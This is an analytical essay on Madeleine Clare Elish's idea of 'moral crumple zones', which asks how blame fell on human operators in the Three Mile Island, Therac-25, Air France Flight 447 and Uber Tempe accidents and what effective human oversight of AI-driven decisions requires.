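# Moral crumple zones and nominal human responsibility for AI-shaped decisions

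## What a moral crumple zone is and how to recognise one

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in her work on accidents in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving car tests. People who work with artificial intelligence may now be in the same position, such as a doctor who accepts a diagnosis from software, a loan officer who signs off on a score, or a soldier who approves a target. In many of these jobs, the AI formally only recommends and a "human in the loop" must approve, monitor or be able to override what it does. Lawmakers treat that person as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the person may have no real power to prevent harm.

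The term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) comes from the part of a car that crumples in a collision, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish allows that a person may end up in this role by accident or because someone intended it.

Her definition also involves a judgement, because it covers only responsibility that people *misattribute* to someone with limited control. Some operators deserve the blame they get, so one has to find out how much control that person actually had before calling anyone a moral crumple zone.

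The idea started with autopilots. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) reviewed the technical, social and legal history of autopilot and cruise control to work out what might happen to liability once driverless cars went on sale. They found that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as automation replaced human action, although one might have expected it to shift from pilots to the companies that made the machines. Their finding is consistent with a US federal regulation that has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. According to Elish, the courts have consistently upheld it.

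The term "moral crumple zones" was in the title by the time Elish presented a draft in Miami in April 2016. The abstract, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, also uses a blunter term for the same people, "liability sponges", and lists aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare as the fields her cases would come from. In the 2019 article, self-driving cars replaced warfare. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the year before.

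### Three Mile Island

The oldest accident Elish discusses is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. This kind of reactor has two separate loops of water. Water in the primary loop carries heat away from the core. Water in the secondary loop absorbs that heat, turns to steam and drives a turbine. If the water stops circulating, the core overheats and can melt. The designers had included at least two of every safety system and expected the automatic controls to handle whatever went wrong.

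At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water to the secondary loop. As designed, the reactor and turbine shut down and a backup water supply started within seconds. But the backup water could not get through, because a worker had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nobody in the control room noticed. Meanwhile, a relief valve had correctly opened to let pressure out of the core, but it then jammed open and the cooling water drained out through it.

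Alarms were going off, and the operators had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water was left. They had to infer the amount from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. From this misleading gauge, they reasonably concluded that the system had too much water, and they shut off the emergency pumps that had come on automatically. The core then went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted. Elish notes that the meltdown did not directly cause any deaths.

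The operators did make things much worse, and the newspapers focused on that. The *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page story on April 11 headlined "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May, headlined "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident", mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often so poorly designed that operators struggle to work out what is going on. *Time*'s "Human error is to blame" covered a report by the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. *Time* also mentioned, with some amusement, that the company running the plant was showing visitors a film that attributed the accident to several causes, including "ambiguous instruments". Elish traces much of the early coverage to press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the regulator. By the summer, at least, the company was publicly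 putting less blame on its operators than the headlines had.

President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by the Dartmouth president John Kemeny, was also kinder to the operators, more so than Elish's account of it suggests. She quotes its statement that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and reads this as contrasting faulty people with working equipment. But the findings in the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* begin with "human, institutional, and mechanical failures", and go on to say that deficient training had left the operating staff unprepared. Shortly before the sentence Elish quotes, the commission explained that by "people-related problems" it meant the whole system that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants, as well as the shortcomings of individuals. Other investigators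 had settled on operator error. The commission agreed with them that leaving the emergency cooling on would have kept the accident small, but replied that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes". Physics Today reported at the time that the commission did not place all the blame on the operators.

On this evidence, the moral crumple zone at Three Mile Island formed more in the press and popular memory than in the official inquiry. As late as 1999, the journalist Mike Gray said in a public television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. He may well be right, but his account leaves out the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and chose not to shut the reactor down. To save time and money, they also had workers cut corners when testing the valves. One of the commission's central recommendations was to pay more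 attention to how control rooms present information to operators. That recommendation addresses the design, and it would make little sense if the operators had been the whole problem.

### The Therac-25

Sometimes the machine does get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect sequence of commands, the machine could release radiation while displaying an error that indicated the patient had received no dose. The technician, relying on the display, would then deliver the dose again. As at Three Mile Island, a person had pressed the wrong buttons. Yet a *New York Times* headline in June 1986 attributed a patient's death to a "Computer Mistake", investigators traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer faced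 numerous lawsuits.

Elish offers several reasons for the difference. First, the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first of them, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, whereas moral crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident. Second, the technician had no way to know that anything was wrong, apart from patients' complaints of pain, while the staff at Three Mile Island knew that the plant was malfunctioning but lacked the information or the authority to fix it. Third, the Therac-25 did not work as its designers intended. Elish thinks that the systems at Three Mile Island and on Air France Flight 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, did perform as designed, which left the people as the only part that could have failed.

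This last reason is shaky. A relief valve that jams open has not performed as designed, and the Kemeny Commission found that equipment failures had started the sequence. The single counterexample also differs from the other accidents in several ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. The point about what the operator could see is probably the most useful, because it suggests that having a little control may, oddly, put a person's reputation at more risk than having none. The technician had effectively no control and escaped blame, while the operators in Pennsylvania had a little and made visible mistakes with it, which others could then blame.

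### Why people monitor reliable machines badly

The operators' position was partly a result of how automation divides work. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a short paper that is still the standard starting point. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave a person to do the rest, which is mostly tiring monitoring and the occasional emergency that the designers could not handle. Because the person no longer does the routine work, they lose the skills they need in an emergency. Better automation makes this worse, since emergencies become rarer and the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training once a plant is automated, although most people would guess that they need less.

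People who oversee automated systems can lose attention as well as skill. Researchers call it automation complacency when people become less watchful because the system they monitor rarely fails. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review what AI developers could learn from past disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They conclude that employing humans as backups to automation is generally ineffective, because people who are not actively in control grow complacent and lose track of the situation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a machine works well nearly all the time. If nothing bad follows, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

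When AI gives advice, human oversight can fail in a slightly different way, through automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. A doctor shows automation bias when she has the scan in front of her but goes along with the software's wrong reading of it, whereas a driver who stops watching the road is complacent. In both cases, the human check is weakest where people have learned to trust the machine most.

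These problems are most acute in the handoff, when automation returns control to a human, often in an emergency. The person has to notice the alarm, work out what the machine was doing, decide what is wrong and act, sometimes within seconds and with skills that may have faded. Elish found that autopilot certification takes the handoff for granted. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be blamed. Google's engineers decided that they could not reasonably solve the handoff problem, and stopped pursuing a car that would drive itself in all but the hardest situations. Elish has told MIT Technology Review that regulators should look at people and machines together instead of at the algorithm alone. For self-driving cars, that would mean asking whether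 a person can reasonably do the safety driver's job.

Automation can still be beneficial overall despite these problems. Elish grants that highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence on human oversight mixed, and cite studies in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems.

### How it differs from a scapegoat, a responsibility gap and "many hands"

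A moral crumple zone differs from a scapegoat, whom others choose to blame, usually to save themselves. A scapegoat may have had nothing to do with the harm, and there may be no machine involved. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone normally did have something to do with the harm, and is blamed because of the way the job is set up. The system includes a role for a human backup, the automation meets its specification, and whoever fills that role becomes, in Elish's words, "the faulty feature of the system". Replacing the person would change very little, because the next one would be in the same position.

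The idea of a responsibility gap comes from philosophy. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. We ordinarily hold people responsible for what they knew about and could control, so in such a case there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. In a moral crumple zone somebody does get the blame, but the two can occur together. Elish suggests that human operators end up filling gaps in accountability because the public wants a culprit after a disaster and the operator is the nearest candidate. A crumple zone can also form where there is no gap. At Three Mile Island, managers and designers could fairly have answered for a good deal, and the talk of operator error drew attention away from them. The remedy for a true gap is a new way of assigning responsibility, but where blaming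 the operator only hides other responsible people, it may be enough to look for those people.

The problem of "many hands" is one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in a 1996 article on computers. So many people contribute to a complex system that it becomes hard to trace a failure to any one of them. Nissenbaum used the example of the Therac-25, which involved several programmers and executives, so the case shows that many hands can obscure individual responsibility without turning the operator into a moral crumple zone. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, think that AI makes the problem worse than it is for other complex systems. Elish's concept describes where the blame tends to end up afterwards, not why responsibility gets lost among so many people.

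Blame can also fall on the operator because an organisation wants it to. Kroll and colleagues list moral crumple zones under "Kick the Can", their term for the habit of pushing hard decisions down to operators and users so that a bad outcome looks like misuse. They imagine a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug. The nurse who serves as the human in the loop takes the blame for not catching the error, and the hospital never has to decide whether the chatbot was suitable for the work.

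### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish four senses of "responsible". To be causally responsible for an event is to be a cause of it, even a minor one. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability means exposure to legal sanction, and moral responsibility means being the author of an event or being open to moral censure for it. The operators in Pennsylvania were causally responsible for the damage to the core, and keeping the core cool was part of their role. Headline writers in 1979 treated moral blame as if it followed from these facts, but it does not. Porter and colleagues also hold that a role is only fair if a person can practically perform it. They argue that expecting a human to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle fails this test.

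A failure can have three separate consequences for the person who signs or supervises: moral blame, legal liability and a duty to explain. Moral blame is how the public, colleagues and victims judge that person. Legal liability is a duty to pay or to undergo punishment. The duty to explain can apply even to someone who did nothing wrong, as when an airline captain owes investigators a full account of a flight she handled perfectly. These consequences often fall on different people. A hospital can pay compensation for an injury, for example, while nobody thinks worse of the nurse. Accountability, as used here, includes both the duty to explain an outcome and the duty to bear consequences for it.

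Elish wrote about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and did not address theories of liability. She does expect these perceptions to influence liability through media accounts and official accident reports, and people who believe themselves at fault may never use their legal rights. Sterz and colleagues suppose that people who feel answerable for a decision will pay closer attention to it, which is the usual argument for making a named person responsible. They also see that a duty to explain could backfire. If overriding the system requires a report and accepting its output does not, someone who cannot put their doubts into words may let the output stand.

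### A working test of control

A simple test for all the cases that follow is whether the person had the information, time, authority and skill to change the outcome. Someone with all four had effective control, and anyone formally answerable for the decision without that control had only nominal responsibility. This is a working test and does not come from Elish, who gives no checklist.

The test's result for Three Mile Island contradicts the headlines. The operators' information was wrong, because the one tank they could go by misled them. Their skill was doubtful, given what the Kemeny Commission found about their training. Time is harder to judge, because the first minutes were chaotic but the core went without proper cooling for most of a day. Their authority was partial, since they could switch pumps on and off but had no say in whether the plant kept running with a pipe that clogged.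 The Therac-25 technicians fail the test even more clearly, on information alone, but they were not moral crumple zones, because the blame went elsewhere. So in each case we also have to ask who was blamed, and then whether anyone made the system safer afterwards.

The test has a more careful relative. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person has four things:

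- causal power, which means that they can make a real difference to the system or its effects (a stop button that does not work gives them only a "pseudo-option");
- epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help;
- self-control, so that they can decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

They also argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, which further supports Elish's use of the word "misattributed". On this account, an operator who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if preventing it was part of the job.

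Authority in the working test corresponds roughly to causal power, and information to epistemic access. Time and skill are not separate conditions among the four. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as undermining the conditions, for instance when a warning leaves only seconds to react. They leave out competence because a person who knows what to do and is able to do it already meets most of the definition. Listing time and skill separately still helps when comparing accidents, because investigators can often establish how many seconds a driver had, or what training a pilot had received, when they cannot establish what anyone was thinking.

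Fitting intentions can be left out for a different reason. A person who had full control and meant harm, or did not care, is simply to blame. Leaving out self-control is trickier. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander, and they conclude that such oversight would become ineffective. A crude version of the working test would miss this because the information was on the screen. It is fairer to ask whether an ordinary person would still have been taking that information in after hours of watching a machine that hardly ever fails. Designers have some influence over that. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws mainly on research into work design and on workshops, and its advice fits the same four conditions. It suggests that making the work motivating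 and satisfying could make good intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop people who have bad ones.

Control in all of these senses comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given setting. They also allow that several people can be responsible for the same risk. A driver or doctor who could have done a little more may therefore deserve some of the blame, but this does not reduce the blame due to the organisation that deployed the system or the company that built it.

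## The crash of Air France Flight 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a harder test of Elish's idea than Three Mile Island, because the pilots had more control than the plant's operators and their mistakes helped kill everyone on board. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later. Much of the early blame fell on the crew, but in May 2026 a French appeals court put all the blame on Air France and Airbus.

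The most detailed account of the flight is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents to improve safety, not to apportion blame. Search teams raised the flight recorders from the sea floor in May 2011, nearly two years after the crash.

### From the iced sensors to the impact

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the airflow. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the pressure inside the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can clear them. The pressure difference then shrinks and the indicated speed drops sharply, even though the aircraft has not slowed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

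At 2:10 a.m. UTC, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The co-pilot in the left seat was 37 and had more than twice as many.

At 2:10:05 the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot on the right said, "I have the controls." The aircraft had started to roll, and he corrected this with large stick movements, but he also pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded twice, very briefly. In about ten seconds he had raised the nose from a normal 2.5 degrees to 11, and the aircraft began a climb that reached 7,000 feet per minute.

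Climbing that steeply at that altitude quickly reduces speed. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying applied full power and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

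By the time the captain returned, at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. The angle of attack soon passed 40 degrees. Seconds later the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The system discards its angle-of-attack readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to be reliable, and it cannot give a stall warning without them. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

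The recordings end at 2:14:28. According to the BEA, none of the three pilots ever worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

### Corrections to Elish's account

Elish relied on a journalist's account as well as the official report, and her account differs from the investigators' in several places. Some differences are trivial. For example, she writes that the aircraft met the ice about an hour and a half into the flight, but it had been in the air for more than three and a half hours. Other differences affect how much control we think the pilots had.

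The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. The pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a "control law". In Normal Law, the computers limit what the pilot can do, so that the aircraft cannot stall even if someone holds the stick all the way back. These protections are separate from the autopilot and also apply when a pilot is flying by hand, although Elish writes that in Normal Law the autopilot's decisions "trump" the pilot's. In Alternate Law, several of the protections are gone, including the one against stalling. Elish writes that the pilot then has primary control, though the computers still interpret the stick, limit the load on the airframe and can give a stall warning. When the probes iced over, the aircraft therefore lost both the autopilot and the protection that would have prevented a stall when the pilot pulled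 back.

Elish also says that the controls allow only one pilot to be in control at a time, and describes one pilot pushing forward while the other pulled back. The flight recorder picked up simultaneous inputs from both sticks, but late in the descent. Earlier, at about 2:11:37, the co-pilot on the left took priority and twice moved his stick fully to the left. His colleague took priority back almost immediately without saying so. Elish's underlying complaint about the design still holds, because the BEA agrees that one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his stick. The BEA thinks this is one reason the co-pilot on the left was at first unaware of the climb.

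The most important disagreement is about how long the crew had to recover. Elish says that recovery was "theoretically easily within reach" even after the captain returned, because the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet. The BEA concluded that by about 2:12 only an "extremely purposeful crew" with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. On this view, the pilots' real opportunity lasted little more than a minute.

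### How much control the crew had

The pilots clearly had authority over the aircraft, one of the four parts of the working test of information, time, authority and skill. Once the autopilot was off, no computer stopped them from lowering the nose. Authority within the cockpit was less clear, because the captain had left without formally naming his deputy. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced co-pilot, who was flying, but the other co-pilot soon took the lead.

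The crew had mixed information. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the co-pilot on that side could tell from his other instruments that they were climbing. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the crew received no message about this. The screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to Alternate Law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

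Other cockpit displays may have encouraged the fatal inputs. A blocked probe also makes the altimeter on this aircraft read around 300 feet too low, so the first pull on the stick may have been partly an attempt to regain height that the aircraft had not lost. Later, the flight director, a pair of green bars that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back. During most of the long stall warning, the bars were set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the co-pilot was probably trying to follow them. He may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. Elish quotes an aviation expert who, in a 1986 article about an earlier Airbus, promised protection from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

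The pilots had 46 seconds between the loss of the autopilot and the long stall warning, and a different alarm sounded for 34 of those seconds.

Their training did not match the emergency either. After basic flying school, the two co-pilots had practised stalls in only one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. The margin before a stall is much smaller at cruising altitude, and Air France had not trained them to fly by hand there. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings within the previous six months, but it did not include the many fault messages that appeared on Flight 447.

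The crew therefore had authority over the aircraft, but they had incomplete information, about a minute to act, and skills they had practised in the wrong conditions. Their responsibility was more than nominal, since they could have saved the aircraft, but they had far less than effective control.

### The crews who did not crash

The obvious objection is that these pilots made terrible errors that other pilots did not. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that if the co-pilot had not touched his stick, the aircraft would have rolled slowly, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. Instead, he kept the nose up while a synthetic voice repeated "stall". Five of the six events listed in the official summary of the accident are failures by the crew.

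The investigators also compared the flight with thirteen earlier cases in which an A330 or the related A340 had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Air France had operated four of those flights. The autopilot disconnected in every case and the stall warning sounded in nine, yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet, apart from five deliberate descents. One crew had invalid readings for three minutes and twenty seconds, longer than the 29 seconds on the left-hand display of Flight 447.

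A fourteenth case, for which there was no crew report, is even closer to Flight 447. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM Airlines A330 pulled their sticks back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them all the way. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. So not every crew would have crashed in this situation, and an account that left the pilots with no responsibility would have to explain these flights.

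The same flights also reflect less well on the companies. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, which told pilots to switch off the automatic systems and set a known combination of pitch and engine power. The BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had used it, and four crews did not identify the problem correctly. Air France's version called for the emergency steps only if the flight was "dangerously affected". Pilots practised those steps at low altitude and tended to associate that condition with being close to the ground. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant.

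For each failure, the investigators asked whether a different crew would have done the same. They concluded that other crews could well have missed the procedure and failed to react to the first brief stall warning. They could explain the initial pull back on the stick by shock and a lack of practice, but could only list possible reasons why the pulling continued. That persistent pulling did most to cause the stall, and it was thus largely this crew's own failing.

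Air France, Airbus and the authorities had known about the icing problem before the crash and had exchanged much technical information about it. Airbus had begun to replace the probes, according to a CNN report that Elish cites, but this aircraft still had the old type. According to the BEA, the companies and authorities did not treat the problem as more urgent because a procedure existed and no earlier flight had strayed far from its path, so they considered the risk to be under control. They had not noticed that crews were not following the procedure.

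This is better evidence for Elish's view than the confusion in the cockpit. The pilots were the official backup for a sensor with a known fault, and the organisations relying on that backup had not checked that it worked. In a way, the thirteen safe flights also made flying more dangerous, because each one made relying on the pilots look sound.

### Certification and the pilot in command

Elish's own argument is mainly about autopilot certification, which assumes the handoff to the pilot will succeed. No autopilot can handle every condition, so its certificate covers a limited set and leaves the rest to the pilot. But Elish says no certificate covers how the two perform together. If they fail as a pair, an autopilot that handed over in time has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned.

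That goes too far as a description of this accident. The American guidance that Elish cites is for small aircraft, not airliners. More importantly, certifying an autopilot does not determine who or what was at fault in a crash. The probes had failed, and the investigators were free to criticise the missing fault message and the way the flight director reappeared.

A narrower version of the argument fits the official findings. Certification assumes that pilots have appropriate training but no exceptional skills. Yet the BEA found that there was no way to check whether a training programme was appropriate. The experts who evaluated the A330 during its certification did not ask for any training specific to the loss of speed readings, and airlines would not have been obliged to follow such advice.

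In a conventional aircraft, a pilot normally has to pull back on the controls as the aircraft slows towards a stall, and so can feel the stall coming. The A330 does not give this cue, which the authorities accepted because its automatic protections would prevent a stall. In Alternate Law the aircraft lost those protections and still gave no cue, so it could slow until it stalled without anyone touching the stick. The BEA thinks this may have contributed to the co-pilot's failure to recognise what was happening.

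Elish pairs the certification argument with 14 CFR 91.3, the US rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. She objects that the rule still holds one person responsible, although control of an airliner is now spread across pilots, software and designers. The rule has a sensible purpose, since someone on board must be able to make the final decision without negotiating, but it assumes that legal authority gives the pilot actual control.

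The regulation is American and did not govern a French aircraft over international waters, so it can only illustrate how aviation tends to assign responsibility. Applied to Flight 447, it would make the captain directly responsible for those four minutes, even though he was out of the cockpit when the speed readings failed and it was probably too late to save the aircraft when he came back. His responsibility would be almost purely nominal.

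### The two French judgments

American news outlets focused on the pilots when the official report came out in 2012. Elish gives the example of CNN, which did not mention the known problem with the probes until the second half of its story. Air France and Airbus also blamed pilot error when they faced charges of involuntary manslaughter in France. All three pilots had died in the crash and could not give their side.

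In April 2023 the first court acquitted both companies. It accepted that there had been errors but found no certain causal link between those errors and the accident, according to 24.hu's *Ítéletet hoztak a 228 ember, köztük 5 magyar halálával járó Air France-katasztrófa* (2026). The prosecution had to prove both negligence and exactly how it had led to the crash, according to To Vima's *Ένοχες για ανθρωποκτονία Airbus και Air France 17 χρόνια μετά* (2026). The prosecutors themselves had asked the first court to acquit, but they then appealed and asked for convictions at the second trial in the autumn of 2025. In France such an appeal is a new trial, in which the court examines the evidence from the beginning.

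On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. It found that Air France had failed to train its pilots for iced probes and to keep its crews properly informed. It also found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not urgently warned the airlines. Both companies deny this, according to Thestival's *Καταδίκη σε δεύτερο βαθμό των Air France και Airbus για την συντριβή*.

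The two courts disagreed about how the pilots' errors affected the companies' responsibility. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". She also called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen". On this reasoning, a company's negligence is still a cause of the deaths if it helped to produce the pilot's mistake. The earlier flights are evidence for her view, because they had shown that the probes could ice over and that crews did not use the procedure.

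The court's word "solely" is harder to defend. The evidence that other crews coped suggests that the pilots' actions also made some difference, though it does not excuse the companies. Only the companies were on trial, so the court did not have to decide whether the pilots were guilty. Even so, its wording overstates the companies' responsibility about as much as the early headlines overstated the pilots'.

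The court fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum for the offence. That is a few minutes' revenue for either of them, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, so the real penalty is the damage to their reputations. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, which would review points of law and not the events in the cockpit. If it finds legal errors in the judgment, a third full trial is possible. No decision had been reported by early October 2026, and lawyers expect the process to take years.

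### What changed after the crash

The probes were already being phased out when the aircraft crashed. By July 2012, when the BEA published its final report, Air France had also changed its maintenance, equipment and crew training, and the European regulator had taken measures on certification. The report contained 41 safety recommendations, including some on pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design and the arrangements for relieving a captain.

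The investigators questioned whether the flight director should reappear by itself after a failure, and suggested that a stall warning that never switches off might help. But analysts told Reuters in 2026 that the crash had not led to major technical changes. If they are right, much of the improvement since 2009 has come from preparing pilots better for the same kind of handoff.

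## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact. She is the only person prosecutors charged over the death. It is harder to call Vasquez a moral crumple zone than the pilots of Flight 447, because she had broken a basic rule of her job, while they made their mistakes struggling with a confusing emergency.

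The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Like the BEA, the NTSB does not assign fault. Its investigators had data from the car's sensors and video of the road and of Vasquez, so the last few seconds before the impact are unusually well documented.

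### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a mapped test route and was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
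|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
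| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. It normally predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along a lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The software therefore treated Herzberg as either a stationary object or a vehicle continuing along the next lane, and for about four seconds neither prediction put her in the car's path.

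The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although it could have predicted such a crossing if it had consistently tracked her as a pedestrian.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had built in a one-second pause, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check whether the danger was real and gave the driver a chance to take over, but the driver got no signal that it had begun. When the pause ended, the software still could not prevent the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software alerted the driver when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

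Removing the pause could have reduced the speed of the impact, but it would not have been enough to prevent it. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and at the permitted rate the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum braking. To avoid hitting Herzberg, the software would have had to predict her path earlier.

The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system might also have prevented the crash. It could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the car was driving itself. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds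 before impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the others.

Volvo had a stake in that result, which relied on the assumption that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

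### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond usefully, so Vasquez's only real chance of reacting in time was to see Herzberg without being warned. An attentive driver often needs about 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, and American road designers conventionally allow a deliberately generous 2.5.

The NTSB considered what an attentive driver would have done. When the sensors first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lanes. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have been fast enough, but 2.5 seconds would have been too slow. A driver probably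 had longer than the NTSB calculated, since at the braking rate that police measured on that road, a car needs only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph.

The Tempe police reached a similar conclusion, but their reasoning is less convincing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), officers calculated that an attentive Vasquez could have reacted 143 feet before the impact and stopped about 42.6 feet short of Herzberg. Phoenix New Times instead describes the 143 feet as the distance at which 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg. If that is right, the calculation seems to allow only about half a second to see her and start braking, which is very quick.

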